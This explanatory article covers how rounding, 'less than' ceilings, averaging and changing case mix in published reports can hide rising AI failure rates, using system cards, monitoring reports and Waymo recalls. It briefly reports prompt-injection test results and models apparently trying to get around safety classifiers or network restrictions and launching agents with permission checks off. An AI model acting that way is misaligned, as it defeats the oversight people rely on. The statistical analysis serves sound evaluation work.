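# How reporting thresholds and aggregation hide small but growing AI failure rates

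## Failure rates, counts and exposure

The failure rate of an AI system is the number of times it fails divided by the number of times it could have failed. Developers, regulators and outside testers use failure rates to decide whether a system is fit for release and to see whether it improves or worsens between versions. Some serious failures, such as encouraging a user's delusion, happen in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A rate that low can increase severalfold without changing any published figure. The tests may be too small to detect the increase, rounding or averaging may hide it, or the people who count failures may never learn of them.

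In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 20,000 test conversations with each of four successive versions of a chatbot and counts the conversations in which the chatbot does something it must not do.

| Version | Failures in 20,000 runs | Failure rate | Rate to one decimal place | Failures a day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.0% | 5,000 |
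| 3 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.0% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.025% | 0.0% | 25,000 |

Someone who sees only the rounded column will conclude that nothing has changed. The last column is calculated as if each test result were the true failure rate. This may make version 1 look better than it is, because zero failures in 20,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.015%. The calculation is also reliable only if real users' conversations resemble the test conversations, and often they do not.

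The figure of 100 million conversations a day is realistic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can weaken people's hold on their own judgement, assumes the same volume. It found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day at that volume. By July 2026 OpenAI was claiming more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A test of 20,000 runs is large by current standards but covers far less than a day's use. Typical test sets have hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

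### What goes into a rate

What counts as a failure depends on the tester's definition, which has to come before any counting. In *Lesson 1* of an epidemiology course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the investigator defines a case, counts cases, divides by a suitable denominator and only then compares rates. A loose definition captures nearly all the true cases but also some false ones, while a strict definition misses some true cases. If the definition changes between two counts, comparing them is worthless. The CDC changed its own definition of SARS several times between March and June 2003.

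Language models raise the same difficulty. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts and scored them under several definitions of failure. The broader definitions also included gibberish or answers where the model should have refused. The measured gap between models depended on the definition used.

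The denominator of a failure rate is exposure, the number of opportunities for failure in a period. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the opportunity for harm to occur. An analyst can measure exposure in conversations, messages, users or, for a driverless car, miles, and the choice of unit can change the trend. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. If the failure rate per message stays constant, these people still encounter 50% more failures a day, so the rate per user rises.

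The expected count of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. Growth here means a rise in the failure rate between periods or versions. The invented chatbot's failure rate grew fivefold from version 2 to version 4, a rise of 0.02 percentage points. The growth is much easier to overlook when it is given in percentage points.

### Two causes of the same rising count

A rising count on its own cannot distinguish a worsening system from a busier one. Here are two chatbots over three months, again invented:

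| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A: conversations a day | 100 million | 200 million | 500 million |
| Chatbot A: failure rate | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Chatbot B: conversations a day | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Chatbot B: failure rate | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.025% |
| Failures a day, either chatbot | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

Chatbot A has become more popular and Chatbot B has become five times as likely to fail, but a reader who sees only the last row can't tell which is which. Growth on A's scale does happen. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer traffic at 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Any failure with a constant rate per message would have occurred nearly six times as many times a day by the end of that year.

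The number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. The bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These rough figures combine OpenAI's published percentages with estimates of web traffic. Allowing for that uncertainty, the researchers' model gave a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per exposure fell, and about 10% that both were rising. In the remaining cases, it could not classify the trend.

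The falling rate in that case means the systems became less likely to give a bad response, but people still received 1.6 million more of them. Anyone deciding how much help to provide needs the count, while a tester checking whether a new version is worse than the old one needs the rate.

### Chance in small counts

Even when the definition of failure is fixed and the exposure is known, a small count fluctuates by chance. The standard binomial model assumes a fixed number of independent runs, each with the same probability of failure. When there are many runs and failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same probabilities and needs only the expected count, λ. The probability of exactly *k* failures is then e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

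A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.005% would fail once in 20,000 runs on average. The formula gives a 37% chance of no failures in those runs, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. A tester would therefore record no failures more than a third of the time, even though the system fails 5,000 times a day in use.

The typical scatter of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value. If 100 failures are expected, the count will usually be within 10 or so of that, an error of a tenth, but if only one is expected, the typical error is as large as the expected count. Estimating a low failure rate precisely therefore takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth takes about ten million.

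A confidence interval expresses this scatter as a range of rates compatible with the observed count. The usual "95%" means that if testers repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true rate (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). People often misread it as a 95% probability that one particular interval contains the true rate.

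For version 4, with five failures, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs from 0.008% to 0.058%, or about 8,000 to 58,000 failures a day at the assumed volume. For version 2, with one failure, it runs from 0.0001% to 0.028%. The intervals overlap, and from these two versions alone the developer could not be confident that the failure rate had changed, though a trend test on all four counts in order extracts more information from the same data.

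Most evaluations use a formula that is a poor choice here. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, relying on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. With zero failures the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, as if the test had proved the system perfect. Version 2's interval would start at −0.005%, an impossible rate. Bowyer and colleagues criticize the formula's use on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, but their algebra also implies that in any large test, even one with twenty thousand runs, the lower end falls below zero when there are one to three failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which for version 4 gives 0.011% to 0.059%, or a Bayesian equivalent, and find the exact interval somewhat wider than necessary.

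Whichever interval a publisher prefers, readers can compute their own from the raw failure count and the number of runs, but not from "0.0%" alone. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs for one saved stage of a model's training, which gives an exact interval of about 0.003% to 0.016%.

### False alarms and missed signals

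Anyone who watches a failure rate for growth needs a rule for when to raise the alarm, and every rule makes two kinds of error. A false alarm announces growth when the rate has not moved. A missed signal is silence when it has. Suppose the established rate is 0.005% and the danger to guard against is a tripling to 0.015%. The Poisson formula gives the error rates for three possible rules:

| Test runs | Raise the alarm at | False alarms if the rate is unchanged | Missed signals if the rate has tripled |
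|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3 or more failures | 8% | 42% |
| 20,000 | 4 or more failures | 2% | 65% |
| 200,000 | 20 or more failures | 0.3% | 2% |

With 20,000 runs, a stricter rule produces fewer false alarms but misses more real increases. Increasing the number of runs tenfold reduces both errors. A developer who tests monthly under the first rule should also expect about one false alarm a year if the system never changes.

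### When failures cluster

All of these figures assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but failures often come in groups. Kim and colleagues tested three language models on school mathematics problems made by varying the names and numbers in templates. In one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. The other two models had their own weak spots, where a single value accounted for more than 80% of failures on a template. Jones and colleagues also find that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour.

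The binomial model still holds when failures are concentrated in a few prompts, as long as every run uses a fresh prompt drawn at random. It breaks down when testers run the same prompts repeatedly, a common way to save effort. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 triggers a failure 5% of the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is 0.005%, as before. A tester who draws 200 prompts and runs each 100 times still has 20,000 runs and an expected count of 1. But about 82% of such tests will contain no failures, because most include no prompt that can trigger one, and about 11% will contain five or more. Under the Poisson model, only 0.4% of tests would contain five or more. So if the developer in the opening example drew a new set of prompts for each version, the jump to five failures could come from one unlucky prompt. Using the same prompts for every version prevents this, though the true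 failure rate stays just as uncertain.

Failures also cluster in deployed systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that affected about 0.8% of requests to its model Sonnet 4 from August 5, 2025. On August 29, a change in how the company spread traffic across its servers began to increase that share. Many more users had problems while others noticed nothing, and the company received confusing and contradictory reports. The failure rate had risen sharply, but whether a user saw any sign of it depended on where their requests were routed.

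### From occurrence to detection to report

A zero in a published record can mean that no failures occurred, that failures occurred but went undetected, or that they were detected but not reported. Readers easily mistake the second and third cases for the first. Mengesha and colleagues list basic problems with AI incident counts, including the mistake of treating missing data as an absence of harm.

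Epidemiologists have long distinguished between infections that never reach a doctor and those that do but go unreported. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) calls the first problem under-ascertainment and the second underreporting. It describes a pyramid with all infections at the base and the official statistics at the tip. In its worked illustration, 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and 55% of those who seek care are reported to the health authority, so 1,000 reported cases represent about 3,300 infections.

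The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. Ignoring false alarms, the number of reported failures is the exposure, times the failure rate, times the share of failures detected, times the share of detected failures that someone reports. Version 4 fails 25,000 times a day at the assumed volume. If monitors catch 40% of those failures and staff report 5% of what the monitors catch, the daily count of reported failures is 500. If the failure rate doubles but staff report only 2.5% of detected failures, the count is still 500. If instead the monitors improve to catch 80% and staff still report 5%, the count rises to 1,000, even though the chatbot fails no more often than before.

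Small tests and thin samples of deployment logs hide failures at the point of detection, because nobody can find a failure in a conversation that nobody ran or read. Imperfect detectors also miss real failures at this stage, and they add false ones. Rounding and averaging hide failures in the published figure after testers have found and counted them. The inclusion rules of incident databases and the severity thresholds in law also apply after detection, and they determine which known events people may or must report. For public databases, Mengesha and colleagues divide the path from harm to database entry into six filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and disclose it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and find that it fits its scope.

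## Rounding and "less than" figures

Suppose a table gives a chatbot's failure rate as 0.0%. The testers may have seen no failures, which is a measured zero. They may have seen a few and rounded the rate to one decimal place, which is a rounded zero. Or the rate may be below the test's detection limit, the lowest failure rate it can distinguish from zero, and whoever compiled the table wrote zero when they should have written "less than 0.01%".

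Developers publish many of their failure rates in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a test of whether Fable 5.1 would obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages, an attack known as prompt injection. Testers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards switched on. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

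Another zero in the same card is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly refuses 0% of harmless requests when developers use it through the API, but gives no count or interval. The model may have refused none of these requests or, since the neighbouring figures have two decimals, the rate may have been below 0.005% and rounded down.

### How much a format can hide

If a chatbot's failure rate rises from 0.004% to 0.04%, it has grown tenfold. At 100 million conversations a day, that is an increase from 4,000 failures a day to 40,000. To one decimal place, both rates are 0.0%. Other formats hide more or less:

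| What the publisher prints | The measured rate could be anything below | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 0% | 0.5% | 500,000 |
| 0.0% | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| Less than 0.01% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.00% | 0.005% | 5,000 |

"Under 1%" is the least informative of these figures. The failure rate could rise 225-fold, from 0.004% to 0.9%, and the publisher could truthfully repeat the phrase in every report. Printing success rates instead doesn't help, because 99.996% and 99.96% both round to 100.0%. Rounding can also exaggerate a small increase. A rise from 0.049% to 0.051% is printed as a rise from 0.0% to 0.1%, which looks like a new problem.

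Rounding also hides differences between rates well above zero. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for users who show signs of suicidal planning would round to 0.2% at one decimal place, and so would 0.24%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports a tie that may be due to rounding. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often prompt injections succeeded against three Anthropic models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against each. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these figures would correspond to single-attempt rates of about 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.10%, which are too close to distinguish at one decimal place. But some scenarios are easier to attack than others, so the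 models may also differ in how their weaknesses are spread across scenarios. Either way, an attacker who made 100 attempts was twice as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5, a difference that the single-attempt figures do not show.

### One measure in three system cards

Anthropic regularly reports a "harmless response rate", the share of replies that don't facilitate harm when testers send the model requests that violate the company's usage policy. The remaining replies are failures. The table compares this rate in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the September 2026 card. The 2026 figures are for the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions an app gives a model).

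| | Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Opus 5, July 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate | 98.76% (±0.29%) | 96.34% (±0.16%) | 94.67% (±0.73%) |
| Failure rate (100% minus the above) | 1.24% | 3.66% | 5.33% |
| Number of prompts or runs | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Languages | English | Seven | Seven |
| Changes to the test | More policy areas, some new prompts | Routine updates | Routine updates |

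This format is better than most, because two decimals and a margin of error are enough to show fairly small changes at these rates. Even so, the cards don't support a trend. The reported failure rate more than quadrupled in 13 months, but Anthropic changed the languages and prompts in that time and released several other models between the first two cards. The first two figures also average runs with and without extended reasoning, while Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers. To separate a change in the models from a change in the test, a reader would need the number of failures, the number of runs, and results for all three models on one fixed set of prompts.

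The comparison between July and September is sounder because Anthropic reports Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 side by side in the September card. Anthropic describes the change as a drop of almost two percentage points in the harmless response rate, which is a 46% rise in the failure rate. It adds that its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the flagged replies actively discouraged drug use. On claude.ai, the company's consumer service, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the failure rate fell from 1.46% for Opus 5 to 0.47% for Fable 5.1.

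Fable 5's harmless response rate on claude.ai changed between the two cards, even though the model had the same name in both. Anthropic reported 98.51% (±0.14%) in July and 99.54% (±0.07%) in September, which lowers the failure rate from 1.49% to 0.46%. A note under the table attributes differences from earlier cards to routine evaluation updates. This is puzzling because no other figure that appears in both tables moved by more than 0.02 points. Comparing Fable 5's rate in the July card with Fable 5.1's in the September card would show a large improvement, although the two models are level within the September card.

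Readers can estimate the missing number of runs from the margins of error. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, they imply about 5,600 runs for Opus 4.1, 53,000 for Opus 5 and 3,600 for Fable 5.1. But the margin for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai implies about 28,000. Either Anthropic ran far fewer tests through the API or it calculated that margin differently, and the tables don't show which.

The margins of error also become unreliable near zero. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic gives the share of harmless requests refused as 0.08% (±0.09%), an interval that starts below zero. Perfect scores have no margin. On single requests about child safety, Opus 5 scored "100.00%" in the July card and "100%" in the September one. Neither card shows how large a failure rate the test could have missed.

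### Ceilings in monitoring reports

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from the system that monitors its internal coding agents. An AI model reads the agents' trajectories (records of what an agent saw and did during a task) and grades suspicious behaviour by severity. Across tens of millions of trajectories, OpenAI reported no real case at the highest severity level and about 1,000 alerts at the moderate level. It reported the frequency of particular behaviours as "less than" a given share.

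If a later report used the same format, readers would learn of a first case at the highest level, provided the monitor caught it and OpenAI hadn't changed the definition. They would learn much less about moderate alerts, because "tens of millions" of trajectories could mean 10 million or 90 million, so the rate could be 0.01% or about 0.001%. If the next report gave 2,000 alerts, again in tens of millions of trajectories, readers couldn't tell whether the rate had doubled or the agents had done twice as much work.

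The vague total loses nearly all the precision of the underlying data. If alerts occur independently, a count of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, or 3%. With exact counts and totals, readers could detect a change of around 10% from one report to the next.

Ceilings such as "less than 0.01%" would show even less. In 30 million trajectories, 0.01% is 3,000 cases, so a behaviour could grow from three cases to 2,999 and still be reported as "less than 0.01%".

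In the July card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of internally monitored completions (individual model outputs). In September it gives the same ceiling for Fable 5.1's attempts to get around restrictions. For a few rarer behaviours, such as planning to launch other agents with permission checks switched off, the ceiling is 0.001%. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did, but nobody outside the company can check this because Anthropic publishes neither the number of cases nor the number of completions.

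A ceiling still has some use as a warning, because if Anthropic could no longer write "less than 0.01%", readers would know that the rate had passed that level. A ceiling on the total is the most useful kind, since ten behaviours, each just under 0.01%, could add up to almost 0.1%. The September card gives an overall ceiling for the circumvention of restrictions, as well as ceilings for the separate behaviours.

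### Non-detects in environmental chemistry

Environmental chemists have long worked with "less than" figures. A laboratory that tests river water for a pesticide can't reliably measure concentrations below a certain level, so it reports a sample below that level as a non-detect, or "less than" the level. *Laboratory Detection Limits, Nondetects, and Data Analysis* explains that the concentration in such a sample isn't necessarily zero. The level may be the instrument's detection limit or another reporting threshold the laboratory has set.

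Statisticians call these values censored, meaning that they know only the range in which each value lies. The same problem arises in medical trials. If a patient is still alive when a trial ends, the researchers know only that the survival time is longer than the trial. Most of the methods in *Nondetects and Data Analysis* (Helsel, 2005) come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such cases.

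As a shortcut, many analysts replace each non-detect with zero or half the limit. Dennis Helsel, then at the US Geological Survey, campaigned against this practice. He warned in *Fabricating data* (2006) that substitution can hide real differences and correlations or create false ones, and added in *Invasive Data* (2007) that it gives poor estimates of trends. *Statistical Analysis of Nondetects in Biogeochemical Data* also criticizes using half the limit, which can lead researchers to declare two groups different when they aren't.

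An invented AI example shows how the damage occurs. A chatbot's failure rate doubles every quarter, and its developer publishes only rates of 0.01% or more:

| Quarter | Measured rate | Published | With zero substituted | With half the limit substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | Less than 0.01% | 0% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.004% | Less than 0.01% | 0% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.008% | Less than 0.01% | 0% | 0.005% |
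| 4 | 0.016% | 0.016% | 0.016% | 0.016% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.032% | 0.032% | 0.032% |

The measured rate grew 16-fold at a steady pace. If zeros replace the "less than" figures, the chatbot seems to have had no failures for three quarters before something broke. If half the reporting limit replaces them, the rate is flat and then more than triples in a single quarter, and the total growth shrinks to 6.4-fold. An investigator using either version would look for something that went wrong in quarter 4, when nothing special happened.

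Substitution does even more harm when the limit changes. Suppose the developer starts monitoring many more conversations and lowers the limit from 0.01% to 0.001%, while the failure rate rises ninefold, from 0.0001% to 0.0009%. An analyst who substitutes half the limit will record a tenfold fall, from 0.005% to 0.0005%.

Better methods leave the "less than" in place. One of them, maximum likelihood, finds the growth curve that makes the whole record most probable, including the first three values falling below 0.01%. A simpler method only compares pairs of quarters. Of the ten pairs among the five quarters, seven show a rise, none shows a fall, and three are undecided because both values are below the limit. Statisticians disagree about which methods work best, and none works well when most of the values are non-detects. If a developer publishes "less than 0.01%" five times in a row, analysts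 can't estimate a trend from those figures.

Chemists report non-detects because their instruments can't reliably measure smaller amounts, but an AI developer usually has a choice. To know that a behaviour occurs in less than 0.01% of completions, the developer must already have the number of flagged cases and the number of completions, or good estimates of both. The developer censors the rate when writing the report, and could avoid this by printing both numbers.

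### Publishing the count and the exposure

The remedy is to print the number of failures and the exposure, together with a confidence interval. If the chatbot whose failure rate rose from 0.004% to 0.04% had 50,000 test runs each time, the developer could report:

- Before: 2 failures in 50,000 runs, 0.004% (95% interval 0.0005% to 0.014%)
- After: 20 failures in 50,000 runs, 0.040% (95% interval 0.024% to 0.062%)

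The intervals don't overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone can also pool the counts with later test results. A developer that wants to keep its total traffic secret could publish the count from a random sample of fixed size instead.

Small rates need a logarithmic scale on a chart, so that equal distances stand for equal ratios. If an ordinary scale runs from 0% to 1% over ten centimetres, a rate of 0.004% sits 0.4 millimetres above the bottom and a rate of 0.04% sits 4 millimetres above it. A reader could easily mistake both for zero. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.004% to 0.04% is as large as the step from 0.04% to 0.4%. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so charts usually mark a zero result at the top of its interval, with an arrow pointing down.

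Some people reasonably object that extra decimals imply a precision that the measurement lacks. In the July card, Anthropic reports a prompt injection test in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.39% of the time without an extra safeguard and 0.43% with it, which makes it look as though the safeguard made matters worse. Anthropic explains that the difference is one successful attack in 2,800 attempts. Rounding to one decimal place would have given 0.4% for both and avoided this misleading impression.

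But rounding can also imply more certainty than the data support. Version 4 of the chatbot in the opening example, with 5 failures in 20,000 runs, had a rounded rate of 0.0%. A reader will take that to mean a rate below 0.05%, yet the exact interval ran up to 0.058%. The figure 0.004% has only one significant digit, since its zeros just show how small the number is, and this is easier to see when it is written as 4 in 100,000. Giving the count avoids implying any particular precision, because "5 failures in 20,000 runs" is what the testers saw. Anthropic cleared up the confusion over its safeguard by giving a count, the number of attacks.

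The objection is strongest where the main source of error isn't chance. In September Anthropic disclosed that some of its earlier prompt injection tests had used the wrong setting. Runs it had labelled "without thinking", including those behind the 0.39% and 0.43%, had allowed the model to reason before acting. With the setting corrected, the 0.39% became 3.57%, or about 100 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts instead of 11. Reporting the July figure with fewer decimals would not have helped, and neither would a confidence interval. The interval would have run from about 0.2% to 0.7%, because intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the set-up.

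## Average scores across categories of failure

A developer who tests a chatbot on ten kinds of request, from medical questions to computer code, often publishes a single score for all ten. This aggregate score is a weighted average, which the developer calculates by multiplying each category's score by a weight and adding up the results, with weights that sum to 1. The weights may be equal or may match each category's share of the test questions or of real conversations. If a category with a weight of 0.1 gets worse, the aggregate score moves by only a tenth as much as that category's score.

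Suppose a new version of the chatbot improves in nine of ten equally weighted categories and gets worse in the tenth. The developer runs 1,000 test conversations in each:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in each of nine categories | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Success rate in the tenth category | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Average success rate | 98.19% | 99.0% |
| Failures in the nine categories | 180 | 90 |
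| Failures in the tenth category | 1 | 10 |

The average score rises and total failures fall by 45%, even though failures in the tenth category grow tenfold. Reporting the average to more decimal places would not reveal this growth, because rounding is not what hides it.

An equally weighted average counts all failures as equally bad. Few people would accept that if the tenth category were child safety and the other nine were matters like arithmetic and formatting. If a failure in the tenth category does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, the two versions do equal total harm (180 + 10 before, 90 + 100 after). If it does more than ten times as much, the new version is worse.

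Weighting categories by real use can make the problem harder to see. If the tenth category accounts for 1% of conversations, the tenfold rise in its failure rate adds only 0.009 percentage points to the overall rate. At 100 million conversations a day, that is 9,000 more daily failures.

### When the mix of cases changes

Weights based on real use also change whenever people start using the system differently. In this invented example, a chatbot's failure rate doubles in both of its categories:

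| | Month 1: failures / conversations | Month 1: rate | Month 2: failures / conversations | Month 2: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 50 / 50,000 | 0.1% | 180 / 90,000 | 0.2% |
| Medical questions | 500 / 50,000 | 1.0% | 200 / 10,000 | 2.0% |
| All questions | 550 / 100,000 | 0.55% | 380 / 100,000 | 0.38% |

The overall rate falls by almost a third because everyday questions, which rarely lead to failures, have grown from half of all conversations to nine-tenths. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) notes that Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that the reversal involves no logical contradiction, because an overall rate depends on each group's size as well as its rate.

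The best-known real example is from graduate admissions. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) analyses data from a university that admitted 30% of female applicants, about 14 percentage points below the rate for men. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. More of them had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

An analyst can remove the effect by holding the mix constant, a method called standardization. With month 1's mix of questions, month 2's failure rates would give an overall rate of 1.10%, double the original 0.55%. The observed fall of 0.17 points therefore combines a rise of 0.55 points from worse performance with a fall of 0.72 points from the change in mix. If the analyst uses month 2's mix instead, the two parts are a rise of 0.19 points and a fall of 0.36 points. Both calculations show that the chatbot got worse, but the size of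 the increase depends on the mix used, so the analyst should report which one it was.

Standardization corrects only for the categories the analyst thought to use. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* proves that a conclusion can reverse again with each new factor, so splitting the data further doesn't necessarily bring the analyst closer to the truth. The analyst needs a reason to think a category matters, such as that it separates different kinds of users or different ways of failing.

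### Scores near the ceiling

A model with a 99.9% success rate fails 1,000 times per million queries and one with a 99.999% success rate fails 10 times, though both rates look nearly perfect. On a 1,000-question benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models), the worse model would get a perfect score 37% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that avoided violations in 99.9441% of cases on internal safety benchmarks, which amounts to more than 500 violations per million queries.

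A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29. Its saturation index compares the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap.

The figure of 29 depends on treating each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, an unusual choice meant to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model fails 100 questions on a 10,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best fails 200. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, yet the index would rate this benchmark as highly saturated. When the researchers used the actual sizes instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only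 18% remained in the same one of five saturation bands.

So a benchmark may still contain useful information even when models' scores on it are close together. Kim and colleagues found that three models with more than 99.9% accuracy on one set of mathematics problems had failure rates from 0.025% to 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference. To measure these rates efficiently, they needed a method that concentrates on failure-prone questions.

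Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may also mean that models have mastered a task, if the benchmark is a valid test of it. But researchers tend to move on to harder benchmarks after that. A developer who retires a test when the model reaches 99.99% will not notice if a later version drops to 99.9% and fails ten times as often.

### Waymo's crash rate and the freeway closures

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes an unusually detailed safety record. It reports that over 271 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

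During the same spring, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes cars passing ramp closure signs in Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June.

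The problem recurred on November 5, when three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California, and six days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then issued two more recalls, one of which concerned closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). This time the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

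Waymo can have both a good crash record and a problem at closures. The 82% figure could not have shown the problem, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hurting anyone is not counted as an injury crash. The figure also covers only surface streets, since Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers.

Including freeways would hardly have changed the overall reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 that human drivers would have had. If all 13 construction-zone entries in April and May had each added an injury crash, the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

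Waymo found the problem by reviewing individual events. Other recalls trace back to single events too, including a car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*) and one that came to a flooded road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). But such reviews don't provide a failure rate. The apparent growth from one to five to seven entries may not reflect a rising rate, because the report that lists them doesn't give the number of closures the cars encountered and mentions other events without counting them.

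Splitting the crash data by crash type and city shows other differences. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, counting crashes regardless of fault. The overall reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ranks the cities differently. It found a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The institute used a different measure from Waymo's. Its study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports, almost twice Waymo's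 rate of injury crashes. San Francisco can therefore rank as Waymo's best or worst city, depending on which crashes an analyst counts and how they make the comparison.

The 82% reduction is also an average over time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. If a software release had doubled the injury crash rate over the last 27 million miles, it would have added about 18 crashes, and the overall reduction would still have been 80%. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the record by software release would leave too little data on each one for firm conclusions.

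### Research on hidden subgroups

None of Waymo's published crash types corresponds to construction closures. Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a dataset contains important subgroups that nobody has labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The affected cases were often rare, poorly labelled or hard to tell apart by eye.

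That paper tried three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can label every subtype in advance, reviewers can look for patterns among the errors, or an algorithm can group similar cases and compare their error rates. All three take work, and *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) calls choosing the right subsets a major challenge that requires extensive knowledge of how a system will be used. Tosh and Hsu studied how to train models that do well in every group in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021). They noted that if nobody knows which groups matter, the training may have to cover a vast range of possible groups.

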